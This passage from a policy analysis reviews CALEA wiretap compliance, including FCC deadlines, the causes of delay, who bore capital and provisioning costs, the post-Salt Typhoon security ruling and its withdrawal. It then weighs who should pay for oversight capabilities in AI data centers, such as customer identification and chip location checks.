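The FCC's reading of the text is strong, but the expectation behind it was hard on companies that had bought packet-mode equipment, because they could not have chosen a compliant model if no manufacturer sold one. The FCC answered that these companies could seek relief under section 109(b), which carried a heavy burden of proof.

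The ruling also changed earlier practice. In its 2001 guide, the FBI had offered to support extensions for packet-mode equipment that carriers had installed at any time after January 1, 1995. From 2006, extensions were useful mainly for equipment installed between January 1, 1995 and October 1998. The FCC required carriers with pending petitions to confirm that the petitions concerned only equipment from before October 25, 1998, and said it would dismiss the rest.

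Carriers that still qualified for an extension now had to explain the delay, give specific dates for compliance within two years, and describe their efforts since June 30, 2002, or since November 19, 2001 for packet-mode equipment. Membership in the FBI's program would no longer be enough, as the Justice Department had urged. The FCC still treated the filing of a petition as a provisional two-year extension unless it ruled otherwise.

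### The 2007 deadline for broadband and internet telephony

The industry's trade association, by then called USTelecom, asked the FCC to start the 18-month transition for broadband and internet telephone providers when the 2006 order took effect, on August 4, 2006. This would have moved their deadline from May 14, 2007 to February 2008. The FCC kept the original deadline and confirmed that it applied to all these services.

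The FCC set a single date, refusing to give smaller companies more time or to wait until the technical standards were complete. It reasoned that companies with later dates would have a competitive advantage, and that criminals might move to their networks. It also reasoned that a single date would encourage manufacturers to develop solutions early, which would help small carriers that could not develop their own.

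In 1998 the FCC set its deadline by counting forward from a published standard. In 2006 it set a date even though the industry had no standards for some newer kinds of broadband, especially for identifying the source and destination of communications. It made no calculation like the one in 1998, but it had reasonable grounds for thinking providers could manage. The standards for internet telephony were nearly finished, some solutions would need only software, and some carriers could use probes at points in the network instead of modifying every router.

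The FCC required each provider to file a short report on the steps it was taking, any problems with manufacturers or installation, and when it expected to comply. It shared these reports with the Justice Department and the FBI. Neither agency would otherwise have known which companies were falling behind, because there were no extension petitions or FBI program for packet-mode equipment.

### Why compliance took so long

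The auditors concluded in 2006 that the long dispute over technical standards was the main cause of delay on wireline equipment. Their audit also contains evidence that carriers delayed because they were waiting to be paid for work on old switches and because nobody had enforced the Act.

**The standards dispute.** The FCC estimated that manufacturers and carriers needed 30 months to comply after a standard was published. To meet the original deadline of October 1998, the standard had to be published by April 1996. TIA had formed a group to write it in May 1995, but the FBI did not publish its detailed requirements until June 1996, when it was already too late to meet the deadline. The industry published the J-Standard in December 1997.

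Carriers and the FBI gave the DOJ Office of the Inspector General different accounts of who was responsible for the delays. One carrier said that software took 18 to 24 months to develop once police had defined what they needed, and some carriers thought the FBI had been slow to define its needs. Another thought the FBI was resisting any standard that did not include everything it wanted, when it could have started with basic requirements and added others later. Carriers also complained that the standards groups gave CALEA low priority and that manufacturers supplied flawed software, which carriers had to fix at their own expense. They wanted the government to provide a place to test the software.

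The FBI agreed that the process was slow but blamed Congress's decision to put the industry in charge. The FBI had one vote in a standards group, and members had rejected its proposals several times. To challenge a standard, it had to petition the FCC and show that the standard was deficient. It would have preferred a rule requiring companies to explain why they could not provide a feature. It maintained that the industry knew what police needed, and documents the FBI issued in 1994 and 1995 already contained the punch-list items. It was open to some government-sponsored testing but had no CALEA money for it, and it was unsure whether it could legally take part in tests that used real customers' communications.

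Both accounts are credible about the years before 1998. The FBI was late with its detailed requirements, and the industry omitted items that the FCC later found the Act required. The FCC also came close to following the carriers' suggestion to start with the basics, requiring the core of the J-Standard first and the punch list later. More than a thousand carriers still asked for extensions, so agreement on the basics was not enough for quick compliance.

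The dispute is a weaker explanation for what happened after 2002. Qwest estimated that the undisputed core already provided about 95 percent of the capabilities CALEA required. Qwest was asking for more time, so it had a reason to understate what was missing, but the FBI had not contested the core. The FCC settled the remaining items in April 2002. Wireless carriers used the same J-Standard, and three of them told the auditors that all 872 of their switches complied. If standards had been the main obstacle in 2006, wireless networks should have been almost as far behind as wireline ones.

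The standards explanation is much stronger for packet-mode services. The FBI canceled the second round of flexible deployment because there were too few standards. In February 2003 it stopped participating actively in work on a wireless broadband standard, and in 2006 it was still considering whether to challenge the resulting standard at the FCC. Some carriers were already upgrading to that standard because it was the only official one. New services also reached customers before a wiretap solution existed. Of the 23 failed intercepts in the FBI's case examples, 16 involved push-to-talk, a service that lets people use mobile phones like walkie-talkies.

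Unpaid work on old equipment explains the wireline delay after 2002 better than the standards dispute does. In the 2006 audit, the wireline carriers whose older switches were not yet compliant had already made all their newer ones compliant, and the FBI's activation talks with the large carriers had produced no agreement until September 2005.

Lack of payment cannot explain the earlier delays, because in 1998 carriers had nothing to install on any switch, old or new. It also does not explain why so many carriers needed extensions, since a switch that the law deemed compliant did not need one. Much of the delay on old equipment was lawful.

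**Lack of enforcement.** As of March 2006, the FBI had filed no enforcement actions under section 108. It believed it had nobody to sue because, as it told the auditors, old equipment was deemed compliant until the government agreed to pay, and the FCC's extensions covered newer equipment.

An industry representative argued instead that if the Justice Department had never gone to court, it must never have had a case in which it could prove that a carrier had broken the law and that police were losing important evidence as a result. He added that carriers were not in fact protected, because the FCC had not ruled on the latest petitions.

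His first argument is overstated, because police had practical reasons not to sue. State and local agencies told the auditors that they avoided the trouble and expense of getting a wiretap order when they already knew the carrier could not comply. One local official said that a judge would be willing to summon a carrier, but the hearing would be three months away. A federal or state wiretap order normally lasts 30 days, and police need the intercept at once, so they often used a traditional wiretap instead. These cases would never have appeared in court records.

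His second point is doubtful too. The FCC's 2006 order indicates that a carrier received a provisional extension when it filed its petition, which would have protected it while it waited for a ruling. The FBI's explanation is therefore mostly right for carriers that had filed petitions. It does not cover carriers with newer equipment that had neither complied nor asked for more time, which the FBI assumed had finished the work.

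For most switches, the extensions and payment rules explain the lack of lawsuits, and enforcement could not have done much while those rules remained in place. A credible threat of enforcement might still have influenced carriers that neither complied nor filed for an extension. The Justice Department evidently thought so, since it asked the FCC in 2004 to enforce CALEA itself. The industry objected that only courts could do that, but the FCC concluded in its 2006 order that its general powers over communications companies allowed it to impose fines and issue cease-and-desist orders. It could also act before any police agency had tried and failed to carry out a wiretap, which removed the main weakness of section 108.

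By then the delay on wireline networks mattered less to the police than it would have in 1998. Almost 90 percent of the wiretaps that courts authorized in 2004 were on portable devices, while 5 percent were for personal residences and 2 percent for business premises such as offices and hotels. The share for fixed locations had been falling since 2000. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General cited this as one reason slow progress on wireline switches had done limited harm to investigations.

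## Who paid for equipment installed after 1995

CALEA made carriers responsible for the cost of modifying newer equipment, but they could try to recover that cost from subscribers through telephone bills. At least one carrier recovered it from police through wiretap fees.

### Capital cost and provisioning cost

Capital cost is the one-time cost of building a wiretap capability. It includes developing or buying the software, installing and testing it, and adding any hardware it needs. A carrier pays this cost even if no police agency ever asks it for a wiretap. Provisioning cost is the cost of carrying out a single intercept, such as a technician's time to set it up and keep it running.

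Section 109 of CALEA determines who pays the capital cost. Title III, the federal wiretap law of 1968, lets carriers charge the police agency that requested an intercept for provisioning it. This distinction mattered most to police, because a carrier that counted its software as a provisioning cost could bill them for it.

### What carriers said they spent

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General interviewed ten carrier officials for its 2006 audit. They said they were committed to complying with CALEA but that significant costs would hinder full compliance. Some gave figures:

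- One wireless carrier had spent about $14 million, mostly on capital and continuing labor. Most of the money went toward intercepting voice calls on its personal communications service and data on an early packet-mode service.
- Another wireless carrier estimated that it had spent about $40 million.
- One wireline carrier had spent nearly $24,000 per switch on 747 switches, or about $18 million in total.
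- Another wireline carrier had spent more than $33,000 per switch on 222 switches, or about $7.3 million.
- An internet telephone provider had agreed to pay a trusted third party about $100,000 to develop its CALEA solution, plus $14,000 to $15,000 a month and $2,000 for each intercept. These amounts did not include the provider's own programming work.

Virtually all of the two wireless carriers' equipment dated from after 1995, so they could not recover these costs from the FBI.

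The carriers reported these figures, and the auditors did not check them. The auditors warned that the figures were not comparable, because the carriers' networks varied greatly in size and type of switch. The carriers also had an incentive to report high numbers, since they were asking the government to share the cost.

The per-switch figures are about ten and thirteen times the $2,500 or so that Verizon and BellSouth accepted from the FBI for activating CALEA software on older switches. The figures probably measure different things. The FBI had refused to pay many of Verizon's operating and support costs, while the carriers that spoke to the auditors could count whatever they considered part of the work. The $24,000 average may also include older equipment. Its 747 switches match the combined total of old and new switches at the company the auditors called Wireline B, 85 percent of which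 were installed before the cutoff.

The FBI's free software licenses spared carriers one expense, but one carrier representative expected the cost and complexity of wiretaps to be "exponentially greater" for packet-mode technology.

The internet telephone provider also said that its programmers working on CALEA could have been developing new features for customers. It worried that the government would require every new feature to comply before launch, which would put it at a disadvantage against foreign providers not subject to CALEA. In 2004, the FCC had tentatively rejected a Justice Department proposal that it identify in advance which new services CALEA covered, partly because it feared discouraging innovation.

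### What police paid for a wiretap

The main complaint police made to the auditors about CALEA was high fees. According to police and carrier officials, a traditional wiretap cost an agency about $250, and one with CALEA features cost about $2,200. One police official complained that carriers did less work for a CALEA wiretap but charged about ten times as much.

The auditors collected fee schedules from police agencies in five states. Some carriers charged a flat fee and others an initial fee plus a daily one, so the auditors calculated the base price of a 30-day wiretap and a 60-day pen register, the usual lengths of the court orders. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General listed these prices for wireless carriers:

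| Carrier | 30-day wiretap | 60-day pen register |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,775 to $2,600 | $1,775 to $2,600 |
| B | $600 to $2,600 | $600 to $2,600 |
| C | $1,600 | $1,400 |
| D | $600 to $1,200 | $600 to $1,200 |
| E, telephone | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| E, push-to-talk | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| F | $1,000 | $1,750 |
| G | $100 to $3,100 | $250 to $3,100 |
| H, new order | $575 to $940 | $1,025 to $1,135 |
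| I | $350 | $350 |
| J | $250 | $250 |

The auditors' summary gives the range as $250 to $3,100, but their wiretap table includes a fee of $100. Carrier G charged both that fee and the highest one. Carrier B charged one agency in Nevada $600 for a wiretap and two in California $1,775 and $2,600. Differences in the work seem unlikely to explain these gaps.

Several carriers charged as much for a pen register as for a full wiretap, which captures much more. This could be reasonable if most of the work was in the setup, but the fees may also have had little to do with the cost of either.

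The auditors could not tell whether carriers were including capital costs in their fees, because carriers refused to itemize their bills. One carrier told them that most of what it billed police was to cover overtime and recover its hardware and software costs. Police had little opportunity to object. The criminal court had sealed the wiretap order, and a billing dispute was a civil matter that had to wait until the criminal case was over. By then, one official said, prosecutors no longer needed the wiretap and had no time to dispute the bill.

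Fees also added up within a single investigation. Most carriers charged the full price again when a court extended a wiretap, and each phone needed a separate wiretap. One agency said that its typical case had five or six targets. At $2,200 per wiretap, tapping five phones with one extension each would cost $22,000, compared with $2,500 for traditional wiretaps.

### How much the fees limited wiretaps

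Of the 82 agencies in the auditors' survey that said they conducted electronic surveillance, 31 (38 percent) said carriers' fees limited how many intercepts they ran. The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration accounted for 45 of the 82 responses, so the survey is weaker evidence about local police, who generally have smaller budgets.

Another 641 agencies, all state or local, conducted no electronic surveillance in 2004. Of these, 526 (82 percent) said they had not needed it and 146 (23 percent) said they could not afford it. Agencies could give more than one reason. The fees probably prevented some wiretaps, but "could not afford" covered equipment as well as fees.

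Police also had to pay for equipment to receive and record intercepts. Agencies had spent between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars on wirerooms, and about $30,000 a year on maintenance. Of the 82 agencies, 16 said the cost of buying equipment limited their intercepts.

The way carriers delivered intercepts could make a wiretap even more expensive. Some delivered them only over a T-1 line, a high-capacity circuit that cost about $1,300 and took up to two months to install. Two wireline carriers told one California agency that they complied with CALEA but that the agency would need a T-1 line to each of their switches. The agency's area had about 225 switches, so installation alone would have cost about $292,500. About 70 percent of the agency's wiretaps were on wireless phones, for which the lines would have been useless. The agency used traditional wiretaps instead.

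### The FCC's 2006 decision on cost

In March 2004, the Justice Department asked the FCC to confirm that carriers alone had to pay for CALEA work on equipment installed after January 1, 1995, to let them recover the cost from customers, and to clarify which costs they could include in wiretap fees. It argued that neither Title III nor CALEA allowed carriers to include their CALEA costs in those fees. It also warned that the fees were making surveillance harder, especially for smaller agencies.

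The carrier that billed police for its hardware and software disagreed. Its representatives told the auditors that capital costs were a carrier's main expense and would keep growing, and that recovering them was "entirely proper". Other companies told the FCC that carriers with few subscribers were less able to bear the cost. Some commenters wanted a national surcharge on telephone bills or a system for pooling costs among carriers.

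In its May 2006 order, the FCC sided with the Justice Department on each of its three requests:

1. **Responsibility.** Carriers pay to develop and install CALEA capabilities on newer equipment unless the FCC finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable.
2. **Wiretap fees.** Carriers may charge police for carrying out an intercept, including one that uses CALEA software. They may not charge for developing, installing or deploying that software, or for modifying their equipment to meet the four capability requirements.
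3. **Subscribers.** Carriers may absorb the cost or recover some of it from their subscribers.

In 2002 the FCC had cited carriers' ability to recover costs through wiretap fees as one reason they could afford the punch-list items. In its second ruling, the FCC said that this was incorrect and that it had made the statement without a full record on the issue.

The FCC reasoned that section 109 already specifies when the government pays for capital costs. If carriers could recover those costs through wiretap fees, they could avoid showing that compliance was not reasonably achievable. The Justice Department called this an "end-run" around section 109(b). The FCC also pointed out that Congress had expressly allowed carriers to seek to recover costs from subscribers and had provided no other source of payment.

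The legal argument is strong because Congress had written a specific rule for these costs, and letting carriers include them in the price of wiretaps would have made that rule largely pointless. A carrier could still reply that each wiretap uses equipment it bought for that purpose, and that businesses normally include such costs in their prices.

There was also a practical reason to keep capital costs out of the fees. If a carrier spent $33,000 on a switch and recovered it entirely from police, 30 wiretaps over the switch's lifetime would each cost an extra $1,100. If police ran only three, each would cost an extra $11,000, which would discourage them from running any. Recovering the same $33,000 from 20,000 subscribers would take a single charge of $1.65 each.

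The FCC still refused to create a national surcharge because it thought one would add to carriers' paperwork and give them little reason to keep costs down. Each carrier therefore had to recover what it could. Mobile companies could raise their prices if competition allowed it. Telephone companies with regulated rates needed permission to raise theirs, and their position was less certain because a board of federal and state regulators had not yet recommended how to divide CALEA costs between interstate and local service. The FCC had asked for the board's recommendation by August 2005.

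Applied to the costs that carriers and police described to the auditors, the order gives these results:

| Cost | Who pays under the 2006 order |
|---|---|
| CALEA software and installation on a switch from 1999 | The carrier, which may try to recover the cost from subscribers |
| A technician's overtime to set up a wiretap | The police agency that requested it |
| A trusted third party's $100,000 development contract | The carrier |
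| The third party's charge of $2,000 per intercept | The police agency |
| The third party's monthly fee of $14,000 to $15,000 | Probably the carrier |
| Wireroom and recording equipment | The police agency |

The monthly fee is the hardest to classify, because the order does not mention recurring charges. A carrier pays the fee, about $174,000 a year, whether or not police ask for a wiretap, which makes it more like a capital cost. If the fee counted as a provisioning cost, a provider with ten wiretaps a year would have to add $17,400 to the bill for each one. In 2006 the providers of internet telephone service told the auditors that they had received no wiretap requests, so they had no police agency to bill.

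In its discussion of costs, the FCC did not set a fee schedule or require carriers to itemize their bills. Police therefore had a clear rule against paying capital costs but no easier way to tell whether a carrier was charging for them. The audit's fee figures all predate the order, so they cannot show whether it lowered fees.

### Security as a continuing cost

Carriers must secure a wiretap capability for as long as it exists, and the cost of doing so does not fit neatly into either category. It recurs like a provisioning cost, but carriers bear it even when there are no wiretaps. Section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to ensure that anyone intercepting communications within their switching premises has lawful authorization and the help of a carrier employee. When the FCC applied CALEA to broadband and internet telephone companies, it gave them until May 2007 to build the capability, but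 only 90 days from the 2006 order's effective date to file their security policies.

Security became a much larger issue in September 2024, when the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into American telephone and internet networks. The FCC said the hack affected at least eight American communications companies, while Jacobs, in *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty*, reported that investigators had found intrusions at more than 200 phone and internet providers. According to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, officials alleged that the hackers stole audio intercepts of telephone calls and many call records.

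The intrusions are not clear evidence that CALEA made the networks less secure. The hackers mostly exploited known flaws in routers and other equipment that would have existed even without any wiretap capability. But CALEA let carriers control wiretaps from one central location, which would also help an intruder who got into that system.

On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 requires carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It reasoned that a carrier that must "ensure" that only authorized interceptions occur has to keep out hackers as well as unauthorized police. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring multi-factor authentication, limiting each employee's access, and fixing known vulnerabilities. The measures had to cover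 the whole company, because an attacker could reach a well-protected switch through an unsecured office system.

The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to adopt plans for managing security risks.

CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom, the trade associations for the wireless, cable and telephone industries, asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, defended it. On November 20, 2025, the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposed rules. In FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the majority gave three main legal reasons:

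- Section 105 covers interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", while the ruling applied to the entire network.
- Courts have generally understood "interception" to mean capturing communications as they are transmitted, while many of the required measures also protected stored data.
- The FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules, which it must adopt after public comment. It had not asked for comments before issuing the ruling.

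The first argument is persuasive because the January ruling applied a duty covering one part of the network to the whole network. The supporters' best answer is that a carrier may be unable to protect its switches without also protecting the systems connected to them.

The two sides also argued about the ruling's burden on carriers. The FCC majority said it would impose "costly new burdens" because it applied the same requirements to every carrier, regardless of size or risk, and did not tell carriers which vulnerabilities to fix first. Some carriers would have had to pay for measures they did not need or already had. The trade associations told the FCC that the ruling would undermine their cooperation with the government. Jacobs reported that they also warned it could divert engineers and security staff from defending networks to compliance paperwork.

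Biden administration officials had called the rules a "critical step" toward making carriers defend themselves against foreign governments, according to Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025). Commissioner Anna Gomez, who voted against the withdrawal, argued that companies had few incentives to fix the weaknesses the hackers had used. She supported voluntary cooperation but said that without enforceable standards, nobody could determine which safeguards a carrier should have had in place.

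The majority's order did not estimate what the January ruling would have cost. That ruling appeared to require both changing default passwords, which should be cheap, and securing every system in a large company, which could cost a great deal. The majority also treated carriers' promises to fix vulnerabilities faster and share more threat information as evidence that regulation was unnecessary, but it described those promises largely in the trade associations' own words.

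Outsiders have had trouble checking whether carriers are now secure. In February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell said that AT&T and Verizon had refused to give her the security reviews they cited as proof that their networks were secure (Broadband Breakfast, *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry*, 2026). AT&T declined to comment. A report the government commissioned in 2022 warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in telephone networks, but the federal cybersecurity agency withheld it for four years, according to Reuters. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards before the Salt Typhoon attacks.

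The FCC does not appear to have issued another ruling on security under CALEA since November 2025. On September 24, 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz announced a bill that would have government and industry write voluntary security practices within 18 months of its passage and review them every two years. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported that carriers could also choose to have independent assessors certify them. Cruz said the bill would avoid "rigid federal mandates" that quickly become outdated. Each carrier would still decide how much to spend on security.

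## Who should pay for oversight capabilities in AI data centers

CALEA included rules on who would pay for wiretap capabilities, but American rules on AI computing have so far not addressed who would pay for oversight. People who propose customer checks for compute providers usually borrow the idea from banks, which must identify their customers. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between compute oversight and CALEA's cost rules. The parallels between the two are therefore inferences from the wiretap record, and hold only as far as AI data centers resemble telephone networks.

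### What current rules would cost

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal covered infrastructure as a service, in which a company rents out processing power, storage or networks. Providers would also have had to certify their procedures every year, report when a foreign person used their service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and make foreign resellers check their own customers.

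In the Federal Register (2024), the department put the annualized cost to companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The high figure is more than 600 times the low one, largely because the department did not know how many companies it would regulate. The low estimate counted a core group of providers, and the high one whole industries that resell cloud services. The department also assumed that half of all providers had a foreign reseller, and asked the public for better information.

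The proposal's estimates of working time are more useful. An employee would need about 20 minutes to identify a customer and keep the records. A company would spend about 274 hours learning the rule and setting up its program, then about 91 hours a year maintaining it. Companies with foreign resellers would spend another 184 hours on those resellers. The proposal left companies to pay these costs.

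The department estimated its own cost at $409,200, based on two employees each spending ten hours per notification on 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000, and the published total matches four hours per notification instead of ten. Either amount is small, but the error makes the estimate unreliable.

The department refused to exempt small companies as a class, arguing that attackers could use any unregulated provider to reach the wider network. It did offer to exempt providers of any size that ran an approved program to deter abuse. Industry wanted to move some of the work to customers. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition asked the department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models.

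The Department of Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the proposal as under review since the comment period closed in April 2024, and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a different capability, security mechanisms for the advanced AI chips that American companies export, so that the government could tell whether someone had diverted them to China or another prohibited destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

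The committee's bill does not force companies to install location trackers or remote shut-off, and it lets existing security practices count as mechanisms. Rehman (2026), who quotes the text at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that inspections are only one of about four options and that the Commerce Department would choose among them. The options differ greatly in cost. Signing a statement about where its chips are costs a company almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel to the data center. A ping-based check requires firmware that lets the chip answer a signal from a server at a known location, and servers in enough places to narrow the distance. If the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light.

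The published estimate leaves out nearly all of this. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. For companies, it estimates only the cost of answering the government's requests for information, which it puts below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a major mandate on business.

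CBO did not count the cost of the location-check mechanisms themselves. Companies already need a license to export these chips and have no right to receive one, so CBO treated the mechanisms as a condition on the license rather than a mandate. This is a reasonable reading of the budget law, but it means a company could spend a great deal on location checks while the official cost to industry stayed near zero.

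Congress does not seem to have found the figure elsewhere either. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026 would have ordered an analysis of what chip security mechanisms might cost, along with incentives for the industry to adopt them. This suggests that members did not already have such an analysis.

The industry has argued more about feasibility than price. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that staff from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips and a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, noted that Nvidia put nothing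 in writing and did not confirm his account. Even if Foster is right, meeting the requirements could still be expensive.

The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defense bill, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still circulating revised language at the start of December. Meanwhile, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. A chip designer can therefore use contracts to impose oversight costs on its customers without any public decision about who should pay.

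Since November 19, 2026, a company has needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, would reach it.

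Companies must investigate their customers, and sometimes their customers' customers, to know whether they need a license. Lawyers warned in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) that exporters must keep records of a data center's customer checks and treat a refusal to supply them as a red flag. As law firms have described it, the rule offers companies no money for this work, and the announcement by BIS (2026) did not estimate its cost.

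| Measure | Status | Published cost | Missing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification for cloud services | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never made final | $270,672 to $171.7 million a year for companies, $409,200 for the government | A narrower range, which needs a count of the companies covered |
| Chip Security Act | Under negotiation on December 1, 2026 | $12 million for BIS over six years, and under $214 million a year for companies to answer requests | The security mechanisms |
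| License rule for remote access | In force since November 19, 2026 | None in BIS's announcement | Customer checks, licenses and lost business |
| On-chip licensing | No federal requirement | Apparently no government estimate | Development, operation and any loss of speed |

The best-documented figures are therefore for paperwork. Functions built into chips come closest to CALEA's capabilities, but Congress has no more of an engineering estimate for them than it had for wiretaps in 1994.

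### How large the bill might be

The companies that would install these functions are very rich. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). CALEA's $500 million is about 0.07 percent of that, or six hours of spending. Prices have roughly doubled since 1994, so the inflation-adjusted share is about 0.15 percent.

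The cost being small for the companies isn't enough reason to make them pay, because it is also small for the government. Federal spending is about $7 trillion a year, and $500 million is 0.007 percent of that. If whoever would notice the cost least should pay, then taxpayers should pay.

The $500 million is also the wrong basis for estimating what oversight would cost in AI data centers, because it was a political compromise unrelated to the engineering of accelerators. Some of the costs of oversight may come as lost computing power rather than spending. If an on-chip function slowed every accelerator by 1 percent, and accelerators made up half of the four companies' capital spending, the lost computing power would be worth about $3.6 billion a year, or seven times the CALEA fund. A function that left speed unchanged might cost a small fraction of that.

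The average also doesn't show which companies would struggle. The Commerce Department estimates that setting up a customer identification program takes 274 hours regardless of the provider's size. That is more than 1 percent of a year's working time for a provider with ten employees, but a negligible share for a company with 100,000. The four large companies could easily pay, and who pays matters least for them.

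### If the government pays

The argument for public payment has three premises:

1. Oversight of AI computing protects the public as a whole.
2. Those who benefit from a protection should pay for it.
3. An agency that must pay from a fixed budget will ask only for capabilities that are worth their cost.

The conclusion is that the government should pay for oversight capabilities out of a budget that Congress sets.

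The first premise leaves out private benefits. A provider that can show where its chips are has a defense if BIS accuses it of smuggling, and an honest exporter gains when its competitors cannot cheat. The second does not match how governments treat most dangerous activities. Neighbors benefit when a factory filters its smoke, but the factory normally buys the filter because it produces the smoke. Whether AI computing is more like the factory or the telephone network, which criminals used but did not own, depends on the risk.

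CALEA's record mostly counts against the third premise. A fixed fund did not stop the FBI from asking for the punch list, or from spending most of the money on licenses whose prices it could not verify. The budget imposed some discipline later, when the FBI turned down a $170 million activation proposal and Congress took back $40.3 million, but by then most of the fund was gone.

Public payment also gave carriers a reason to wait. A compute provider that expected the government to pay for usage records would have the same reason to delay building them.

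### If the compute provider pays

This argument treats oversight as an ordinary cost of running a data center, like fire safety:

1. A capability is cheap if the builder includes it from the start.
2. The provider chooses the equipment and runs it, so it can find the cheapest way to comply.
3. The provider can recover the cost in its prices.

If all three are true, the provider should pay, because that arrangement costs everyone least.

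The first premise is weak for location checks and on-chip licensing, because most of that work falls to Nvidia or another accelerator designer, not to the compute provider that builds the data center. Telephone carriers likewise depended on switch manufacturers. A provider that buys most of its chips from one designer has less bargaining power than the FBI had when it bought licenses for the whole country. The premise is sounder for customer identification and usage records, which the provider can add to the account and billing systems it already runs.

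The problem with the second premise is that the cheapest way for a company to comply may be the least useful to the government. If a signed statement and a ping-based check both satisfied the law, most providers would choose the statement. The House committee's bill avoids this by letting the Commerce Department choose the method, but then providers no longer find the cheapest one themselves.

As for the third premise, a provider with long contracts may have to absorb new costs for years. Its contracts also may not entitle it to the information it has to report. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that existing agreements to buy computing capacity may not give suppliers enough information about who uses it. Large providers could spread a fixed cost over more customers and undercut small providers.

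The record on newer telephone switches still supports this answer. The five wireline carriers in the 2006 audit had made all of their newer switches compliant, largely with software that the FBI had bought. A duty on the provider seems to work once someone has developed the capability and put it on sale. But an agency that pays nothing has little reason to stop adding requirements, so they need some other limit, such as a fixed list in the statute, as CALEA has with its four capabilities.

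### If the AI developer or customer pays

A third view looks past the data center to the people who use it:

1. The danger comes from what a customer does with computing power, such as training a model that can carry out cyberattacks.
2. Whoever creates a danger should bear the cost of controlling it.
3. Providers can identify those customers and charge them.

So developers of dangerous systems, or the customers who rent large amounts of computing power, should pay.

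The first premise fits usage records but not chip location checks. Smugglers and their buyers, not a developer that trains a model lawfully in Ohio, create the risk that an accelerator will end up in China. Charging that developer for location checks would make it pay because of other people's crimes, as telephone subscribers did when carriers added the cost of wiretap software to their bills.

The second premise is most persuasive when payers can lower the charge by reducing the danger. A flat fee on every hour of accelerator time would not let them do so, because a hospital analyzing X-rays would pay the same rate as a company building a cyberweapon. If oversight cost $500 million a year and five million accelerators each ran for 8,000 hours, that fee would be about 1.25 cents an hour. Congress could instead charge only for training runs above a certain size, but some developers would then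 keep their runs just below that size or divide them among providers.

This makes the third premise the hardest to meet. Under the new license rule, a company must look for customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warned that the rule also reaches customers that train or supply models for such companies. These customers have strong reasons to hide these ties, so the ones a provider can easily identify and bill are the honest ones.

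In many of the largest data centers, the provider and the developer are the same company. Google, for example, both owns accelerators and trains models on them. Where they are separate, a provider that legally owes the cost will try to pass it on to its customers, and customers that legally owe it will look for a cheaper provider. Whoever legally owes the cost still loses money if the work costs more than expected, and so has the strongest reason to control it. Customers can do very little to control the cost of functions built into equipment.

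### If payment depends on the installation date

CALEA's own answer was to divide the cost by the age of the equipment, with the government paying for switches in service by January 1, 1995. Applied to data centers, the argument runs:

1. Owners of existing equipment could not have planned for a requirement that did not yet exist.
2. Later buyers can choose equipment that already meets it.
3. A date separates the two groups clearly and cheaply.

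The government should therefore pay to modify old accelerators and sites, and providers should pay for new ones.

The first premise is weaker for AI chips than it was for telephone switches. Congress has been considering location checks since May 2025, so anyone who has bought accelerators since then has had some warning. But companies cannot sensibly build for every bill before it becomes law.

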